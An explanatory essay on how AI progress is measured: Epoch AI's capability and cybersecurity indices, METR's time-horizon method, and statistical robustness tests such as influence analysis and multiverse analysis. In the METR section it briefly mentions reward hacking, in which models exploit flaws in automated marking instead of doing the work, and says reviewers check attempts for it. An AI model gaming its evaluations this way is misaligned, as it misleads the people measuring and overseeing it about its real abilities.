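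The pattern could simply reflect which models have scores. Most are recent, so old, easy benchmarks mainly have results close to 100%, which Lewis concedes could make their curves look flatter than they are. The three measures would agree whether the acceleration is real or they share a fault, so it would be more informative to follow old and new models on a fixed set of tasks outside mathematics and programming, with people marking the work.

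### A cybersecurity index and the lead of one model

The choice of benchmarks mattered even more in a dispute about how well models can hack. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index like the ECI and compared both models with the trend since early 2025.

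Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The sceptics had some basis for their view. Some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, such as Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles.

The gap became visible when two harder benchmarks came out. ExploitBench has 41 real flaws in the Google Chrome engine that runs web pages' code, and gives partial credit for each of 16 steps towards full control. ExploitGym has 898 flaws, including some in the Linux operating system, and gives credit only for full control. In both, the model is told about the flaw and has to build the attack. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos's lead to these two benchmarks, AISI's simulated networks, and a test, designed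 and run by Anthropic, of attacks on digital contracts. An index made only from the older puzzles could well have shown the two models almost level.

Some of the results left out of the index favored Mythos. It finished AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model finished it. The index uses the average number of steps completed, which AISI had not published for Mythos, so this success did not count. Mythos also did far better than earlier models on Anthropic's own exploit-building tests, but Epoch AI left those results out, partly because nobody knew the highest achievable score.

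Splitting a test into several benchmarks gives it more weight in the index. AISI's hacking puzzles count as four benchmarks, one for each level of difficulty. ExploitBench counts as one, although Epoch AI considered entering each of its 41 flaws separately. That would have given ExploitBench, on which Mythos excelled, much more influence.

The scoring rules differ too. AISI averages over single attempts, while OpenAI counts one of its simulated networks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would score 10% under AISI's rule and 81% under OpenAI's. Comparisons within a test are still fair because every model faces the same rule, but scores approach the maximum sooner under a more generous one. With a 20% chance per attempt, a model would score 97% under OpenAI's rule, which leaves little room to detect anything better. Epoch AI treated 65%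 as the maximum score on ExploitGym because many of the software flaws in it do not allow full control. That figure is uncertain, but any maximum from 50% upwards gave similar results.

The mix of benchmarks could also explain why Mythos looked ordinary on one index but not on another. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outsiders' estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's general ECI, while on Anthropic's own index it made about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and multi-step tasks, while the ECI depends more on hard mathematics.

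Some comparisons depend less on which tests are used. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used AISI's own tasks and found leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones. Epoch AI later estimated a similar gap of six to seven months, but the two estimates are not fully independent because the cybersecurity index Epoch AI used includes some of AISI's tests.

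### A skill the index hardly measures

The index provides little evidence about Anthropic's other claim, that Mythos is much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Most of the tests in the index reward exploiting flaws, and only one is explicitly about defence.

Records of real vulnerabilities seemed to fill the gap. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average. In June, they disclosed about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos, according to Epoch AI.

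But these organisations were also a selected group. They had used Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to secure important software, which offered up to $100 million in free usage. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

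The code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This is a single, unusually well-checked project, so the result may understate what Mythos could find elsewhere. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too, and that its advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. To measure the improvement in finding flaws, someone would have to give old and new models the same code and budget, then count the confirmed flaws each one finds.

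## Measuring task length: the case of time horizons

Most benchmarks have no natural unit, so analysts need a formula like the ECI's to put them on one scale. METR instead measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. A horizon of two hours means two hours of human work. METR does not count the AI's own working time, which may be only a few minutes.

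### From a stopwatch to a horizon

The suite that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Of these, 66 are very short software tasks, 157 come from a collection called HCAST, and 5 are long machine-learning problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench. The easiest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

METR measures a task's length by paying professionals with about five years of relevant experience to attempt it as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of 2.5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that 29% of the tasks have no valid measurement,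 for example because too few people succeeded. METR uses an expert's estimate for those tasks.

Each model typically attempts each task six or eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Reviewers at METR then check suspicious attempts for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the marking instead of doing the work, and they can change the mark.

METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the length of a task in human time,

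chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. The fit gives two numbers for each model. The first, h, is the length at which the chance of success is 50%, so it is the time horizon. The second, β, is the slope: the larger it is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten to twenty.

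METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 therefore has a weight of 1/4, and the whole family counts four times as much as a task in a family of its own, instead of 16 times as much without the weights.

For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, which gives

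80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours when β is 1 but only about 1.2 hours when β is 0.6. Two models with the same headline figure can therefore differ by a factor of 2.5 in the length of task they complete 80% of the time.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The method estimates horizons without using release dates, so it does not force them to grow exponentially.

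A model that succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks may consistently pass some of them and consistently fail others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if tasks of equal length were equally hard and attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. The time a task takes a human therefore leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model.

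### New tasks and a faster trend

The January 2026 suite replaced an earlier suite of 170 tasks. METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling times changed as follows.

| Models in the trend | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
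| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With a doubling time of 109 days, horizons grow about 10-fold a year, and with one of 89 days, about 17-fold. The models were the same, but their estimated horizons changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. The same effect appears using only the endpoints, GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which were released 986 days apart. Their old horizons of 5.4 and 289 minutes imply one doubling every 172 days, and their new horizons of 3.5 and 320 minutes imply one every 151 days.

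The trend since 2019 hardly changed, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. METR did not run its three oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on the new tasks, and used their old horizons in both columns. Because those early points stayed fixed while GPT-4's horizon fell and GPT-5's rose, the series curves upwards slightly more. The new tasks therefore strengthen the case that progress sped up around 2024.

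METR notes that the new doubling time since 2023, 131 days, lies within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but it is only just inside. That interval also describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the new suite keeps most of the old tasks. METR itself concludes that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

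The software that runs the tests changed at the same time. On identical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes under the new software, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. METR thinks the software change explains a relatively small share of the overall change, and three models it tested on the new suite scored almost the same under the old and new software.

### A model at the edge of the suite

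As of March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. After METR found a mistake in its own analysis, Alexander Barry of METR examined how much such figures depend on the method of analysis. The fitting program had penalized large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. Correcting this lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong models, so it had also made progress look slightly faster.

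An error in the slope distorts the estimated horizon most when a model is near the limit of the suite. A model that passes 50% of four-hour tasks has a horizon of four hours whatever the slope. A better model that passes 70% of them has a horizon of 9.3 hours if the slope β is 1, but 16.4 hours if β is 0.6. If there are few longer tasks to test it on, the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve. The results therefore become more sensitive to the method as the suite saturates, even if METR tests every model equally carefully.

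The shortest tasks have a surprising influence on the slope, β. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, a β of 1 implies a 0.14% chance of failing a one-minute task, and a β of 0.6 implies 1.9%. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, and a few such failures are so improbable under a steep curve that the best fit is a shallow one. Barry tested this by changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Opus 4.6's altered results were strictly better than its real ones, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

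Barry's other changes had these effects.

| Change | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| No task counts as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Small |
| Private tasks only | Mostly within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for frontier models | Perhaps 20% higher |
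| No weighting by family size | Less than 10% | Less than 10% |

One of the alternative curves, which gives every model the same slope, is arguably better than METR's. It made the smallest errors when Barry repeatedly left out a family of tasks and predicted the results on it. It puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian later also found that a shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

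The check on private tasks excludes the public ones, about 15% of the suite, in case a developer trained on them. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.5 had success rates between 0% and 50%, while Opus 4.6 had rates between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

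The 12-hour figure is therefore probably not the result of cheating, but four tasks can change it substantially. A rule that applied to models with a horizon of at least one eight-hour working day would cover Opus 4.6 if METR used all its tasks, but not if it used only the private ones.

### Nobody knows exactly how long a task is

The formula treats each task's length as known. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the error to a factor of about 1.7. But only 5 of the 31 tasks that METR lists at eight hours or more have measured human times.

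These errors can inflate a model's horizon. Tasks rank among the longest partly because their recorded times were too high, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. Barry tried to remove this bias by adding extra noise to the lengths and extrapolating the change in horizons back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes with private tasks only. The method is rough, since adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. The eight-hour cap is a simpler check on the same problem. Some models still had horizons above eight hours with the cap, so a few greatly exaggerated lengths cannot fully explain the long horizons.

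Leaving out people's failed attempts causes an error in the other direction. If four engineers try a task and only the fastest finishes, in two hours, METR records two hours, although the others would need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. If that range applied to Opus 4.6 and both corrections were right, the model's horizon would be roughly 10 to 11 hours, close to the original estimate. Both corrections are uncertain, so I would not treat this as strong support for that estimate.

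METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time humans need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead let difficulty follow a flexible rising curve, the same for every model, and found that difficulty barely increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two steps look the same on METR's chart.

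Their curve predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era. The curve's horizon estimates for some of these models lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same horizons.

A flat stretch like this could create a false acceleration, because a small gain in ability would raise a model's time horizon from 2 minutes to 30. METR's published figures seem to be largely free of this distortion, but by accident. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore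 show models' relative ability at software tasks more accurately than it shows their time horizons in minutes and hours.

### Why the trend is steadier than the points

If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the line on METR's chart moves up, but its slope and the doubling time stay the same. An error in one model's horizon has a limited effect on the line, which also depends on all the other models. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes removes only 0.74 of a doubling, or two to three months of progress at METR's recent rates.

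Kwa and colleagues used this property in the 2025 paper. They made thousands of random changes to their data and recalculated the date at which the trend would reach tasks that take a person a month. With their measured doubling time of seven months, a tenfold error in every horizon would shift such a date by only about 23 months, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. Similarly, in ErnestScribbler's November 2026 check, a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

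This steadiness depends on the errors being similar for old and new models. They were not similar in January 2026, when new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon and raised GPT-5's. ErnestScribbler suggests another possible exception, that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the longest tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR recorded, so recent horizons would be too low and progress would be faster than the chart shows. The published data cannot be used to test this.

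A steady doubling time also does not establish that the growth is exponential. In a February 2026 reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss found that four growth curves fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Even small changes in doubling time can shift a forecast by many months. If a 16-hour horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a working year of 2,000 hours after 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it gets there in about 21 months, and if each takes 10% more, in about 38.

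METR's general defence of the exponential is that it fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. This is good evidence against those two curves, but they are extreme alternatives, and the comparison does not rule out an exponential whose growth rate is slowly rising. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential pattern, but they did not test it either.

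Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were wrong by an order of magnitude. A month later, Barry changed the curve and found a difference of about a factor of two. Barry had not yet tried models in which tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for AI, but thought they were relatively unlikely to move the results outside METR's intervals, which are wide, often a factor of two in each direction.

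### Few tasks, and tidy ones

*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post by shash42 from December 2025, raised the problem of thin coverage. If only a few tasks cover the lengths at which the best models are improving, a developer can raise a model's measured horizon by training it on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to. The old suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. On those tasks alone, a model with a true success rate of 50% would often score 13 percentage points too high or too low by chance. With a β of 0.6, an error of that size moves the horizon by a factor of 2.5. With the 31 tasks of that length in the new suite, the factor is 1.8.

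METR does not dispute this. Barry calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of every change in the table above. METR replies that its intervals already allow for it, because it calculates them by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts. Doubling the number of long tasks narrowed the intervals considerably, with the upper limit for Opus 4.5 falling from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But resampling the same list cannot show how the estimates would change with kinds of task that are not on it, such as work with unclear goals.

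In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin criticizes what people conclude from the chart. He observes that those who share it often imply, or say outright, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That would follow only if METR's tasks resembled people's jobs and its human completion times resembled the times of people who know the job.

METR concedes much of this. Its testers come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. Someone familiar with the project might be much faster, by up to a factor of ten according to Naam. METR also states that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and results that a program cannot score. It replies that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, although from very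 different levels. But when METR tried the method on video understanding, human completion time was a poor predictor of which tasks the models could do, and Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Records of real work suggest how large the gap is. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's two figures, with each group of tasks placed at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives these rough horizons.

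| Month | Slope (β) | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.0 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 0.66 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, but the 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam gets 16 minutes for OpenAI too, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR-style 80% horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. The March and October 80% figures in the table lie far outside the range of the four success rates, so they depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Even so, they give reason not to assume that the two horizons always grow together. METR has found very similar trends at 50% and 80% on its own tasks, and expects the same at higher reliability.

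### The November 2026 measurements

The old suite could not measure the newest models accurately, and in May 2026 METR warned against relying on any horizon above 16 hours. METR published its next results on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

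A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is slower than METR's January estimate of 89 days for models since 2024 and faster than its estimate of 131 days for models since 2023. These differences don't show that progress slowed or sped up, because the tasks and the models had both changed. Comparing single horizons across the two suites has the same problem. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so reaching 27 hours took 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The difference from 3.6 months could come partly from ordinary error in either endpoint and partly from the new tasks.

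The longer tasks also reopen the question of how human time relates to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising with human time beyond a day as it does for shorter tasks. If it rises slowly, horizons could grow quickly with little gain in ability, as in the range from 2 to 30 minutes. If it rises steeply, horizons could stall while models keep improving. Plotting each new task's difficulty for AI against its human time, as Nguyen and Fithian did for the old suite, would show which is happening.

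Human performance is becoming a less useful yardstick. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. METR has therefore added more open-ended tasks that require judgement. Models are improving on these too, but from a lower level. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. To express such results as a horizon in hours, METR would first have to decide how good an evaluation or a judgement must be to count as a pass.

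## Testing a conclusion against all the reasonable choices

The trends described so far changed when analysts started the data at a different model, used a different curve shape or treated four long tasks differently. Analysts can check for this sensitivity systematically with several general tests, each of which can find problems that the others miss.

An invented example shows how they work. Suppose the best score on an index rises by 9, 11, 10, 9, 8 and 16 points in six successive years, and an analyst concludes that progress is speeding up. A straight line fitted to the six gains rises by about 0.71 points per year.

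### Leaving out models and groups

The simplest test is to remove one data point, refit the line, and repeat this for every point. Removing any of the first five years leaves the slope positive, but removing the sixth changes it to −0.4, so the claim depends on that one year.

This test misses faults that two points share. If the gain in the seventh year is also 16, no single removal reverses the slope, even if both large gains come from the same flawed benchmark. Analysts can check for this by removing whole groups, such as all the models from one developer or all the benchmarks on one subject. Trends are usually based on so few models that a computer can also try removing every small group. With 17 models, there are only 833 ways to remove one, two or three of them.

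How to group the benchmarks isn't always obvious. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that using an AI judge to mark the answers increases the similarity between two benchmarks more than being designed to measure the same concept does. An analyst who removed one subject at a time could therefore miss an error common to all the AI-marked benchmarks.

A claim can also fail a group test even when the change is real. If only one company has sped up, the acceleration will disappear when that company's models are removed. The right response is then to narrow the claim to that company.

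Whether a trend bends is often less sensitive to data selection than when it bends. In a LessWrong discussion, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an analyst repeatedly left out points from METR's time horizons and refitted a bent line. Half of the breakpoints fell within eleven weeks, between February and May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. Epoch AI's fit put the bend in October 2024, later than at least three quarters of these dates. These fits don't date the bend precisely enough to support an explanation that depends on the exact month, such as the release of a particular model.

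### Luck in the sample and choices by the analyst

Epoch AI's interval for the slope ratio comes from a bootstrap, which resamples the dataset with replacement. Each sample is as large as the original dataset, but some models appear more than once and others not at all.

Related models should enter or leave the sample together, because their errors are correlated. If each family has five models and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the correct interval is about 1.7 times as wide as one that treats the models as independent. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* resamples by model family for this reason. The method needs a reasonable number of families, since with three developers there are only ten different resamples.

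Even a well-designed bootstrap repeats the analyst's own choices in every resample. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the slope ratio on the ECI was 1.3 to 3.1, but starting the same data at GPT-3.5 gives a ratio of 3.6. Resampling rarely produces a similar dataset, because a random resample omits all three of the earliest record-setters only about one time in twenty. Running more resamples would not help. Collecting more models might not help either, because more data reduces sampling error but may not reduce the gap between the results of two codings.

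### Refitting at each past date

A walk-forward test shows what the analyst would have concluded at each earlier date, using only the data available then. In the invented example, the slope is +0.5 after three years, −0.1 after four, −0.4 after five and +0.71 after six. Someone who announced an acceleration whenever the slope was positive would have announced one in the third year, withdrawn it in the fourth, and announced another in the sixth. The fit to all six years does not reveal that the first announcement would have been withdrawn.

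A walk-forward test needs the data as they stood at each earlier date, and those are hard to recover. METR's new task suite changed the horizons of old models, and new benchmark results can change their ECI scores. Unless someone saved the earlier tables, the test has to use today's table, which contains information that nobody had at the time. The rules can also contain hindsight, as Epoch AI's separate trend line for reasoning models did.

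### The smallest set that reverses a result

Large datasets contain too many groups of points to try removing each one. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) calculate in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* that checking every set of four points out of 400 would take over 33 years at one second per analysis. Their method instead gives every point a weight of 1 and calculates how fast the result changes as each weight changes. This rate is the point's influence. The method ranks the points by influence, removes the most influential ones until the predicted result reverses, and then refits without them to check the prediction.

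For the slope of a straight line, the influence has a simple formula. Let t̄ be the average date, e_j the residual of point j (its distance above or below the line), and S the sum of the squared deviations (t_j − t̄)². With weights w_j, least squares chooses a line for which

Σ w_j × (t_j − t̄) × e_j = 0

Starting from equal weights, a small increase in w_i adds (t_i − t̄) × e_i to the sum per unit of weight. The slope has to change to bring the sum back to zero, and each unit of extra slope lowers the sum by S. Moving the whole line up or down makes no difference, because the deviations from the average date add up to zero. So

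influence of point i = (t_i − t̄) × e_i / S

Removing the point reduces its weight from 1 to 0, which changes the slope by roughly minus this amount. A point matters most if it is far from the line and near the beginning or end of the period, and the newest model is always at the end.

In the invented example, t̄ is 3.5 and S is 17.5.

| Year | Gain | Residual | Influence | Predicted slope without it | Actual slope without it |
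|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.29 | −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 11 | 1.57 | −0.13 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 10 | −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 9 | −1.86 | −0.05 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 8 | −3.57 | −0.31 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 16 | 3.71 | 0.53 | 0.18 | −0.40 |

The formula correctly picks out the sixth year but predicts that the slope would stay positive without it. The prediction is wrong because one point in six is a large share of the data, and the sixth year had pulled the line towards itself. Dividing the influence by 1 − 1/n − (t_i − t̄)²/S, where n is the number of points, gives the exact change for a single removal. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the method to gene activity, also notes that the approximation works best for small subsets. For a trend through a dozen models, refitting the line without the removed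 points is better.

The method is more useful for thousands of data points. In a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households, Broderick and colleagues found that removing one household changed the estimated effect on business profit from −$4.55 to +$0.40 per fortnight. The original estimate had a standard error of $5.88, so its sign was already uncertain. But removing 15 households, less than 0.1% of the sample, produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03.

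Standard errors do not measure this kind of sensitivity, because they shrink as the sample grows, while the effect of removing the most influential 1% of points settles at a fixed size. If the influences follow a normal distribution, removing that 1% can move an estimate beyond its 95% interval once there are more than about 5,400 points. Broderick and colleagues recommend more caution in applying such results to other populations, rather than discarding them. In small datasets, the standard error is often large enough to show that an estimate is uncertain before any points are removed, as in the invented example, where the slope is 0.71 and its standard error is 0.68.

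### Two votes out of 57,477

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Chatbot Arena and similar datasets. Removing two of the Arena's 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, swapped the top two models, which were both versions of GPT-4. In each removed vote, a user had preferred a far weaker model's answer to GPT-4's. Huang and colleagues refitted the ranking each time, so these reversals are exact results, not predictions.

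| Dataset | Comparisons | Removals that swap the top two | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

MT-bench has 80 carefully written questions, and most of its human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions make its ranking more stable. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since the version with an AI judge is also fairly stable. MT-bench also compares only six models, which may be further apart. The size of the gaps clearly matters, because when Huang and colleagues took the second-placed model out of the Arena data, reversing the lead took 38 votes instead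 of two.

The two votes do not mean that the Arena's ranking was probably wrong. When Huang and colleagues instead removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, the top model stayed first in all 100. Finding the two decisive votes takes a deliberate search, and a small error in the data would be very unlikely to affect exactly those two. The safest reading is that the leading models were nearly tied, so a rule that attached consequences to first place would have been arbitrary.

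The Arena also publishes ranks that treat models as tied when their bootstrap intervals overlap. Removing 29 votes changed which models shared first place in these ranks too. The search can prove that a ranking is fragile but not that it is robust, because it can miss a group of data points that have a large effect together but little influence individually.

### Running every combination of choices

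The tests so far change the data but keep the method. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposed a multiverse analysis, which runs every consistent combination of reasonable choices. It reanalysed a psychology study that reported that the effect of fertility on women's religiosity depended on whether they were single. Processing the raw data required five decisions, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating" is single. These gave 120 usable combinations in the first experiment. The published combination gave a statistically significant result (p = 0.012), but only seven of the 120 did.

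In the second experiment, 88 of 210 combinations gave a significant result. Significance depended mainly on the definitions of "single" and "fertile", while the rules for excluding participants made little difference. The researchers could therefore have improved the study most by asking a clearer question about relationships, which would also have cut the number of combinations from 210 to 70.

The four refits of Epoch AI's record-setting models are a small multiverse analysis, combining two starting points with two shapes of line. Changing the starting point nearly doubles the slope ratio, whereas changing the shape alters it by less than a fifth. All four ratios are above 1, so the conclusion that progress sped up holds in every refit, but only two are above 2, so the claim that its pace at least doubled depends on these choices. Adding four ways to prepare the data, three lists of benchmarks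 and two rules for reasoning settings would give 96 combinations.

*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) presents a similar method that plots the estimates from lowest to highest and shows the choices behind each one underneath. Large versions are becoming easier to produce. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), for example, used AI agents to run multiverse analyses of ten research papers. Under each curve, it marks the three choices that most often overturned the published result.

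### Why the share of combinations is not a probability

All the combinations use much the same data, and one lucky score can affect every one of them, so 90% of the combinations can show an acceleration without an acceleration being 90% likely. Simonsohn and colleagues illustrated this by testing a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Of 1,728 reasonable analyses, 1,704 pointed in the claimed direction. The researchers then shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times, so that any link between name and deaths was due to chance, and reran all the analyses each time. About 16% of the shuffled datasets showed at least as much agreement among the analyses.

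Only 37 of the 1,728 analyses were statistically significant, and 85% of the shuffled datasets had at least that many. By contrast, a finding that job applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer replies was significant in 85 of 90 analyses, which would almost never happen by chance. Analysts of AI trends cannot shuffle release dates this way, because scores clearly rise over time. They can instead run every combination of choices on simulated histories with a constant trend.

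Redundant choices can also inflate the share. Starting Epoch AI's data on 1 February, 15 February or 1 March 2022 leaves the same 14 record-setters. Counting these dates as three separate options alongside December 2021 would put the ratio above 2 in six of eight combinations instead of two of four, with no new evidence. Simonsohn and colleagues exclude redundant analyses for this reason, but they accept that experts will disagree about which analyses are reasonable.

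Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, worry that analysts treat choices as arbitrary when they are not. METR's original fit, which mistakenly penalized steep curves, is not a reasonable alternative to the corrected one, and including it would only make the result less clear. The choice between exact-match scores and token probabilities isn't arbitrary either, because they measure different things. The hard cases arise when nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, such as how far back a trend should start. For these, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend using a multiverse to explore the data rather than to settle the conclusion.

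All the combinations may also share an assumption that nobody varied. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method looks for a single breakpoint, although real accelerations may be more gradual. Trying more combinations of benchmarks and filters would not show whether that assumption is wrong.

### When the newest model carries the change

When a real acceleration begins, only one or two models can show it at first, so removing them will always make it disappear from the data. Globaia reports that METR's November 2026 estimate for Anthropic was higher than the company's own mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. The higher estimate is fragile because it depends on those models, but they are also where a recent change would appear.

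In the invented example, the seventh year would help to settle the matter. Another gain of 16 would raise the slope to 1.04, and it would then take two removals to reverse it. If the sixth score was lucky, the next gain would probably be only about 3, because the sixth score already includes the lucky points, and the slope would fall to −0.36. Until then, the evidence for a change is fragile, but that is not a reason to believe that nothing changed. Someone who must decide before the next model arrives has to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of missing a change, and a robustness test does not measure either one.

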